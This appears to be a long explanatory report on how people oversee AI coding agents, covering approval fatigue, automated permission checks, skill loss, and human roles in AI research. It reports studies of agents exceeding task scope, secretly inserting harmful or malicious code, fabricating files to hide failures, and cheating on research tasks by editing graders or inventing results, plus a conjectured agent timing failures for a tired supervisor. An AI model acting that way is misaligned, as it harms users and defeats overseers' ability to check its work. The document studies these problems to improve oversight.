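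Approval prompts protect the user only if she reads them. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or hurry rather than growing trust in the agent.

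### One dangerous command

To measure how well people review approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode's automated check.

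The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check allowed. The other two figures in this table can be calculated from these.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review the commands the check missed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

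Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had answered 50 or more prompts may have been answering quickly from the start.

Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, could explain more of the failure, since each command follows steps that were fine in a task that seems to be going well. If so, sending people fewer prompts would help only a little.

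### How much of this holds outside the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in agents that run for hours without waiting for a person. It also built the check and commissioned the test, so the planted commands may have been of a kind the check was designed to block. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the result, though, because in an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%.

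The testers had little to lose if the agent deleted a folder in a study environment, whereas the hotel's engineer would have to explain the missing reservations. She might well look harder. The test also covered only one kind of mistake, a plainly dangerous command. Subtler mistakes would probably be harder for people to catch, and perhaps for the check too.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

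That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but these people answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A second group saw ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight of the required actions. The ten included all seven out-of-bounds actions, and people still approved 46% of those. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some people may have been glad of the extra help. Most people in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

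Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had requested it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

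This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if auto mode prevented no harm. For example, if serious harm occurred in six of every 1,000 sessions in both modes, and the safety systems flagged those six among 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones per 1,000, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

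The experiment's main result probably holds despite these limitations. Developers working on their own code would have to catch plainly dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did to match the check. But the 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to other settings, and the comparison of flagged sessions doesn't establish that auto mode halves real harm. No one tested reviewers who had been told to look for danger and given time to do it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

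Many users, though, would not otherwise have reviewed the agent's actions carefully. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### What people do object to

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of its plans. A user may reject a plan because they want something else, rather than because they caught a mistake. Even then, they are shaping the work, which approving a command rarely lets them do.

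She also has more information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows whatever the script contains. Better prompts would help there. They would have helped less in Anthropic's experiment, where the danger was clear from the text.

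Independent evidence also suggests that people concentrate on whether the agent is doing what they wanted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command, though this may be partly because risky commands come up less often.

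*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. These users pushed back often, but mostly after the agent had produced something they could judge.

The hotel's front-desk manager would probably object to a plan that let wedding guests move single rooms, but the engineer might approve a command to delete the bookings table if it was the sixtieth approval prompt of the afternoon.

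### Reviewing the result instead

If people are better at judging results than commands, perhaps they could check the agent's work after it runs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. The developers set limits for the agent beforehand, planned with it and reviewed what it produced, but they rarely watched it work.

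The developers used shortcuts when they reviewed the agent's work. Many treated its plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, which Dhanorkar and colleagues see as a sign of automation bias. One developer said of an unfamiliar library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!"

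The shortcuts save time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard them as laziness. But an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss the same case that the code does. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They were interviewed in the summer of 2025, when they were delegating fairly small tasks, and skimming is riskier when an agent has worked for a day.

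Reading the code carefully doesn't solve the problem either, because some actions leave no trace in it. An agent can delete data or read a file of passwords and still deliver a good program. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance.

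Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. People who delegate more may hear about more problems, and awareness probably doesn't make anyone careless. All of these figures are self-reported.

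*Coding With "Enemy"* studied more than 100 developers working with an agent that secretly inserted harmful code, and found that 94% failed to notice. Reviewers can still prevent harm. During a UK government test in July 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. But the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. Judging outsiders' code is part of a maintainer's job, while someone approving their own agent's commands mostly wants it to get on with the work.

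Large volumes of code also make mistakes harder to catch. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents write. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that close to nine in ten of the code changes agents submit on GitHub have only one person overseeing them.

### When an automated check decides

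Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As Anthropic originally described it, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without any check, because the user can review and reverse the edits later. A separate model checks most other actions, including most commands. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

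The check is weakest at determining what the user agreed to. In Anthropic's early tests, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

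In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this independently with three coding agents. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. The researchers recorded the agents' actions and ran each product's permission check on them twice, once with the original request and once with an added sentence stating the request's limits.

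| Product | Out-of-bounds actions approved, original request | Same actions, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Same actions, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checks did far worse than auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found, so no reviewer could have known them without being told. Using a stronger model for the check didn't reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none tried to go out of bounds.

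This gives people a more useful job than answering prompts, because the person who knows the limits can state them before the work starts. But Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users may not think of every limit, and many are reluctant to commit to limits in advance. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of out-of-scope actions, fewer than the people who had reviewed every action one by one.

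The new default is probably safer for people who were clicking through prompts anyway. They also lose little participation, since approving a command contributes nothing to the goal or the plan. Experienced users were already approving more actions automatically and interrupting more often.

But the prompts also showed the user what the agent was doing and gave her a chance to redirect it. Now she has to decide for herself when to check on it. In *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, which would be better than replacing the prompts with nothing. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, the share in which the agent wrote nearly all the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over half in recent months. The rise began before auto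 mode became the default, so the default can't be the only cause, but it makes working this way easier.

At the hotel, the engineer could turn on auto mode and spend the time she saves reviewing the plan with the front-desk manager. They could then tell the agent to leave group bookings alone. If she starts a second agent instead, the check will probably still stop a command that wipes the database, but without that instruction it will have no basis for blocking one that moves a wedding party's rooms.

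## Does using AI wear down the skills that supervision needs?

If an automated check handles the routine commands, the hotel's engineer steps in only when something unusual goes wrong. By then she may not have written any booking code for a year. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft. When designers thought operators were unreliable, they automated as much as they could and left the operators whatever tasks they didn't know how to automate.

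Those tasks were mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may have become a beginner again. She also has to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires more skill than running it normally.

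Operators learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had run them by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience. Software companies may be in a similar position now, if the engineers who review agents' code learned by writing their own.

Watching is hard too, because even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring the operator to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't easily tell when one of those decisions is wrong, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

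### Losing track of the work

People who run a process themselves build up situation awareness as they work, which is a sense of what the process is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over an automatic plant doesn't have that time. The automatic controls may also have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer could.

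In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris called this the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". When people switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it, they lose situation awareness and do worse when they have to step in. Suppose the hotel's agent stops after three hours because a database change has failed halfway. An engineer who had been answering email would have to work out which tables had already changed while guests were trying to book, whereas she would have known if she had made the change herself.

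She might do badly because she has lost a skill, because she never acquired it, or because she has it but wasn't paying attention. More practice could restore a lost skill, but it wouldn't help someone who knows databases well but wasn't paying attention.

### Do experienced doctors lose a skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The centres then used it on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

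The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

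The study compared results before and after the centres began using AI, but Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

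Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged more than 27 years of experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would make the drop mainly a problem of attention.

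A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and their rates before and after using AI did not differ significantly after adjustment.

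The two results can both be right, because Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors no longer had the AI. Any harm might therefore wear off. But the Norwegian figures are also compatible with a fall from about 28% to 23% among experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors may also have improved enough through ordinary practice to hide a loss.

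*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

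### Learning something new with AI

There is more evidence about people who never acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

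Developers who used AI scored 50% on average, while those who didn't scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how developers used the AI. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the better learners may just have asked better questions. Anthropic also notes that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict what someone knows in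 a year.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested memory over a slightly longer period. Students with AI did better on a coding assessment (89% against 69%) but worse on a quiz about the material, both immediately and 48 hours later. By then, 12 of the 29 who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 who hadn't.

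However, AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. AI also improved learning on average across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed.

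The instructions may explain much of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them according to their performance. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. An engineer with a deadline is probably more like the developers.

Contractor and Reyes also found that students who had AI write their essays got high marks for them, but had no advantage when they wrote without it a week later. That comparison has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because students chose how to use the AI. But Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by having it withhold answers. This raised later test scores in four of them. So how people use AI seems to affect what they learn.

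The effects over a career are much less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice looked more AI-assisted improved more slowly, except among people linked to elite competitions. The study was observational, so slower learners may have turned to AI more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments that measure learning are small and the companies that see millions of people using AI don't measure what those people learn.

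### Effort and attention

Some of the harm appears too quickly to be skill loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. They gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning. In the second and better-controlled experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

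These adults had learned fractions years earlier, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. But they practiced less during the session, and perhaps had less patience once they stopped getting answers. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants asked for help more often when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once they had to work alone. Participants in both experiments had little reason to try hard, so the effect could be smaller in work that people care about.

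*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is more widely cited but deserves less weight. Nataliya Kosmyna, Pattie Maes and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of people writing essays, and reported weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. Liu and colleagues list it among studies limited by small samples. The finding is also hard to interpret, since someone who writes less of an essay would presumably show less of the brain activity involved in writing, even if their ability to write had not declined.

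### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents recreate Bainbridge's ironies. They start from the premise that agents make serious mistakes that developers can't rule out by testing beforehand and people can't reliably spot in the finished work, so someone has to supervise an agent while it runs. Such mistakes are well documented. But the supervisor may not need to be a person, since an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment.

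They then argue that good supervision takes situation awareness, knowledge of the subject, and enough concentration to question a plausible answer. This seems hard to dispute.

The evidence is mixed on the next premise, that long use of automated systems weakens these abilities. People who delegate to AI while learning do seem to learn less, but the evidence that experts lose skills comes mostly from one study with a serious confounder. None of the experiments above followed people who supervised agents for months, which is the case that matters.

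Finally, Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents do little to compensate. They say a user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each action is safe, and the record of plans, tool calls and reasoning she relies on grows faster than she can read it. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed coped by skimming, which is reasonable support for the premise that users can't keep up with the record.

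Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a company that adds approval prompts could end up with worse supervisors. The evidence so far better supports the more modest conclusion that people supervise agents badly under current conditions. We can still only guess whether the same people would get worse over several years.

### When tired approvals become training data

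They also describe how the problem could compound. A tired supervisor approves plans that read smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains the next model on them, the model learns to write plans that are easy to approve. Supervisors then find it even easier to stop checking, and their approvals become less reliable.

Suppose an alert engineer approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. Training on her approvals would strongly favour sound plans. When she is tired, she still approves 90% of sound plans, but she also approves 80% of unsound ones, or 95% if they come with a confident summary. She would then approve unsound plans with confident summaries more often than sound plans with plain ones, even if nobody intended this.

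Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts varies. The apparent approval fatigue in Anthropic's experiment fits the first step. Developers do train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that flattered them. They give less evidence that developers use the approval of an agent's actions as a training signal. It is conjecture that such training makes plans harder to scrutinise, and nobody seems to have observed the whole loop in a deployed agent.

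Mitchell and colleagues suggest an even worse version, in which an agent learns which failures its supervisor is likely to miss. Other researchers have caught agents fabricating files to conceal a failure, but haven't caught them timing this for when a supervisor is tired. To guard against both versions, Mitchell and colleagues want developers to audit approvals against an independent measure of how good the supervision was. For example, a developer could have a fresh reviewer recheck a sample of approved plans before using any approved plans for training.

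### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

Some of the remedies in the same paper make people think when they make a decision. One is to have a supervisor record her own view before she sees the agent's. The hotel's engineer might write down how she would change the database, then look at the agent's plan. If she saw the plan first, it could anchor her judgement, and she might never think of an alternative. Her notes would also show how often she had disagreed with the agent.

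Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of remedy directly in *To Trust or to Think*. They studied "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think analytically when they use an AI's advice. These designs significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with only explaining the AI's recommendations. But people tended to perform better with the systems they trusted and liked less. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, who may need the help least.

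A company that judges its product by user ratings would therefore be tempted to remove the feature that makes supervision work. The method also takes time, so the engineer could reasonably write down her own view of a plan, but not of each of 200 commands.

Batch review would reduce the number of decisions. The agent finishes a set of related changes, such as all those to the cancellation page, and shows them together. The engineer can then see how the changes relate, which is hard to see when she reviews commands one at a time. Batch review suits only changes that she can still reverse, or that the agent has prepared but not yet applied.

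Planted errors measure whether someone is still paying attention. The company inserts a known mistake into the agent's work, and if the engineer misses it, she takes a break, moves to another task or gets more training. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Planting only a few errors and revealing them straight after the review might avoid this. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff.

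Rotation moves staff between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, to limit how long anyone supervises without a change. Regular unaided practice is meant to preserve the skill. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. But the Polish doctors worked without AI for almost half of their procedures, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

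None of this helps much if the reviewer stands to gain from approving the agent's work, as an engineer does when their bonus depends on launching the new booking page by Friday. Mitchell and colleagues would give the review to someone who doesn't stand to gain, and drop targets that reward sheer output. At a small hotel company, that might mean paying an outsider, who would know less about the bookings.

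Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people supervising agents. It would make sense to match the remedy to the problem. Rotation and planted errors address inattention, but a junior engineer who has never repaired a database needs to practise repairing one.

### Will the problem go away?

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the person has to follow a long plan while it runs. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their first point is stronger than their second. People may well adapt, but the easiest way to adapt is to stop checking an agent that is usually right, which would seem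 to work until the agent made one of its rare mistakes.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and records to solve the problem, and some of their own remedies are tools. But a better display doesn't shorten a ten-hour shift, and a tired person may not read an explanation. A wrong explanation can also mislead her. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar effect when their improved display left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

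The most ambitious objection is that alignment will make supervision obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such alignment, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail at least one of them. They add that training on people's preferences can't be enough if those people are poor judges of what they approve.

That reply is a reason not to drop supervision now, but it doesn't show that people must do most of the supervising. Automated checks could take over more of the routine work as they improve. The people who remained would face fewer but stranger failures, and Bainbridge expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in operator training. A hotel company that saves money by letting an agent write its software might have to spend some of the savings on having engineers practise the agent's usual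 work.

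## What part do people keep in building AI?

The companies that sell AI agents also use them to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. People still mostly chose what to work on. If AI took over that part too, a system could design and train a better successor, which could then do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, and the idea dates back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines.

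Recursive self-improvement is hard to define. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a meeting in October at which a group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with it and soon found that they had to agree on what the term meant. If it includes AI doing some of the steps while people do the rest, it has already begun. If people only supply more hardware and give approval while AI does everything else, they are in the loop but may not understand what they are approving. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, says that experts also disagree about how likely a dramatic acceleration in AI progress is.

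### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose a different goal called co-improvement, in which people and AI do AI research together and developers train AI specifically to be good at that. The AI would help researchers choose problems, build benchmarks, think of methods, design and run experiments, and work out what went wrong. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, point out that AI became good at coding after developers put a lot of effort into it, and they expect the same of research collaboration. They want better research rather than more papers, and they want both the researchers and the AI to become more capable.

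They claim that this would be both faster and safer than leaving AI to improve itself.

Weston and Foerster argue that AI will advance faster if people and AI work on it together. They say that past advances came from changes of approach, such as training large networks on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and that each took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends. Because people and AI are currently good at different things, together they should find the next such change sooner. But Weston and Foerster also say that AI is "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully, and they expect it to overtake people in more and more ways. Their argument therefore holds only while people add something that AI can't.

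It could fail even earlier than that, because people take time. Suppose a round of research takes ten days, two of which people spend choosing a direction and judging the results. If agents do the other eight days' work ten times faster, a round takes 2.8 days. If agents did everything at that speed, a round would take one day, so involving people saves time only if their judgement cuts the number of rounds by a factor of more than 2.8. If agents work a hundred times faster instead of ten, a round takes 2.08 days with people and 0.1 without them, and the factor rises to almost 21. People could then slow the research down even if their judgement is still better than the agents'.

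The safety claim doesn't depend on speed. People who take part at every stage have more chances to notice that the research is heading somewhere harmful, or that the goal they gave the system leaves out something they care about. That seems right as long as they can follow the work. Conitzer doubts they could if self-improvement took off, because the process would be too fast and the judgements too complex. Judges already tend to defer to fairly simple risk scores when deciding on bail, so it would be hard for anyone to push back against a superhuman AI that argued its successor was safe.

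Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. This fits a little awkwardly with their wish that people always remain a necessary part of decisions, because once such a system exists, people would be necessary only if somebody insisted on it. Co-improvement therefore looks more like a safer route to self-improvement than a permanent alternative to it.

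Some evidence suggests that AI can't yet be trusted to police its own research. Li and colleagues at Meta, who also trained models with simulated users, built HackBench from 169 records of agents that had cheated on AI research tasks, for example by editing the program that graded them or by inventing results. The researchers had inserted the cheating themselves in 128 of the records. They then asked other models to find the offending commands. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how much of the cheating a model finds with how often its accusations are right. But the researchers didn't test people on this task, and people might do worse. The median record had 264 commands, only one of them a cheat, and was over a million characters long, which would take a person around 12 hours to read.

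### Who should design the tests?

Li, Weston and colleagues also tested how much people contribute to benchmark design, which is one part of AI research. Researchers learn little from a benchmark once models get almost everything right, so somebody has to keep inventing tasks that are hard and worth solving.

In the AutoBenchmark experiment, an agent running on Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 built a benchmark, either by itself or with human direction. It decided what to measure, wrote ten tasks with reference solutions and marking rules, and had two models attempt them. It then revised the benchmark using the models' scores and an AI reviewer's criticisms, over ten rounds in all. The experiment included the reviewer because an agent rewarded for difficulty could write impossible tasks. In one round, the score fell to the lowest of that run so far, but the reviewer judged the tasks infeasible,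 and the agent had to go back to an earlier version.

With brief direction, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should test, while with detailed direction, a person wrote a full specification and picked the sources the agent should build on. Rebuttal Bench, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model can tell if a reviewer's criticism of a paper has been answered. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that others have already tried and abandoned. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, attempted the best version from each run, with a lower score indicating a harder benchmark.

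| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Brief | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | Brief | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 |

Detailed direction produced harder benchmarks on both subjects. The effect on Rebuttal Bench was large, and larger still for a small Nvidia model that the agent hadn't designed against, whose score fell from 81 to 39.1. On Graveyard Bench, Opus's score fell by only 6.3 points, less than the value of one task on a ten-task benchmark.

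The unaided score of 98.0 is harder to interpret. It comes from a single run in which the agent also picked its own subject, so it might have done better on another try or with another subject. Because the detailed specification always came with hand-picked sources, the experiment can't separate their effects, and the agent may mainly have needed good sources.

A third benchmark, on repairing faulty training programs, comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's advice. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92, and the agent seemed stuck. The researchers then continued the run in two branches with the same agent, subject and sources. In one, a person told the agent to set a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by how the program behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from that branch and 88.1 on the best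 from the other. This comparison also rests on one run of each kind, but the advice was short and the difference is large.

In autumn 2026, people still seemed to add something to this kind of work, mostly when they were specific. This supports the premise of Weston and Foerster's claim about speed, but the experiment didn't test the claim because it didn't compare how long it takes to build a good benchmark with and without people. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

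Anthropic's June report describes an April 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

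Anthropic also looked for signs that models are getting better at choosing a direction. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic points out that the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases, so the figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. But the rise between the two models gives some reason to doubt that choosing a direction will stay a human speciality.

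### From doing the work to managing it

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

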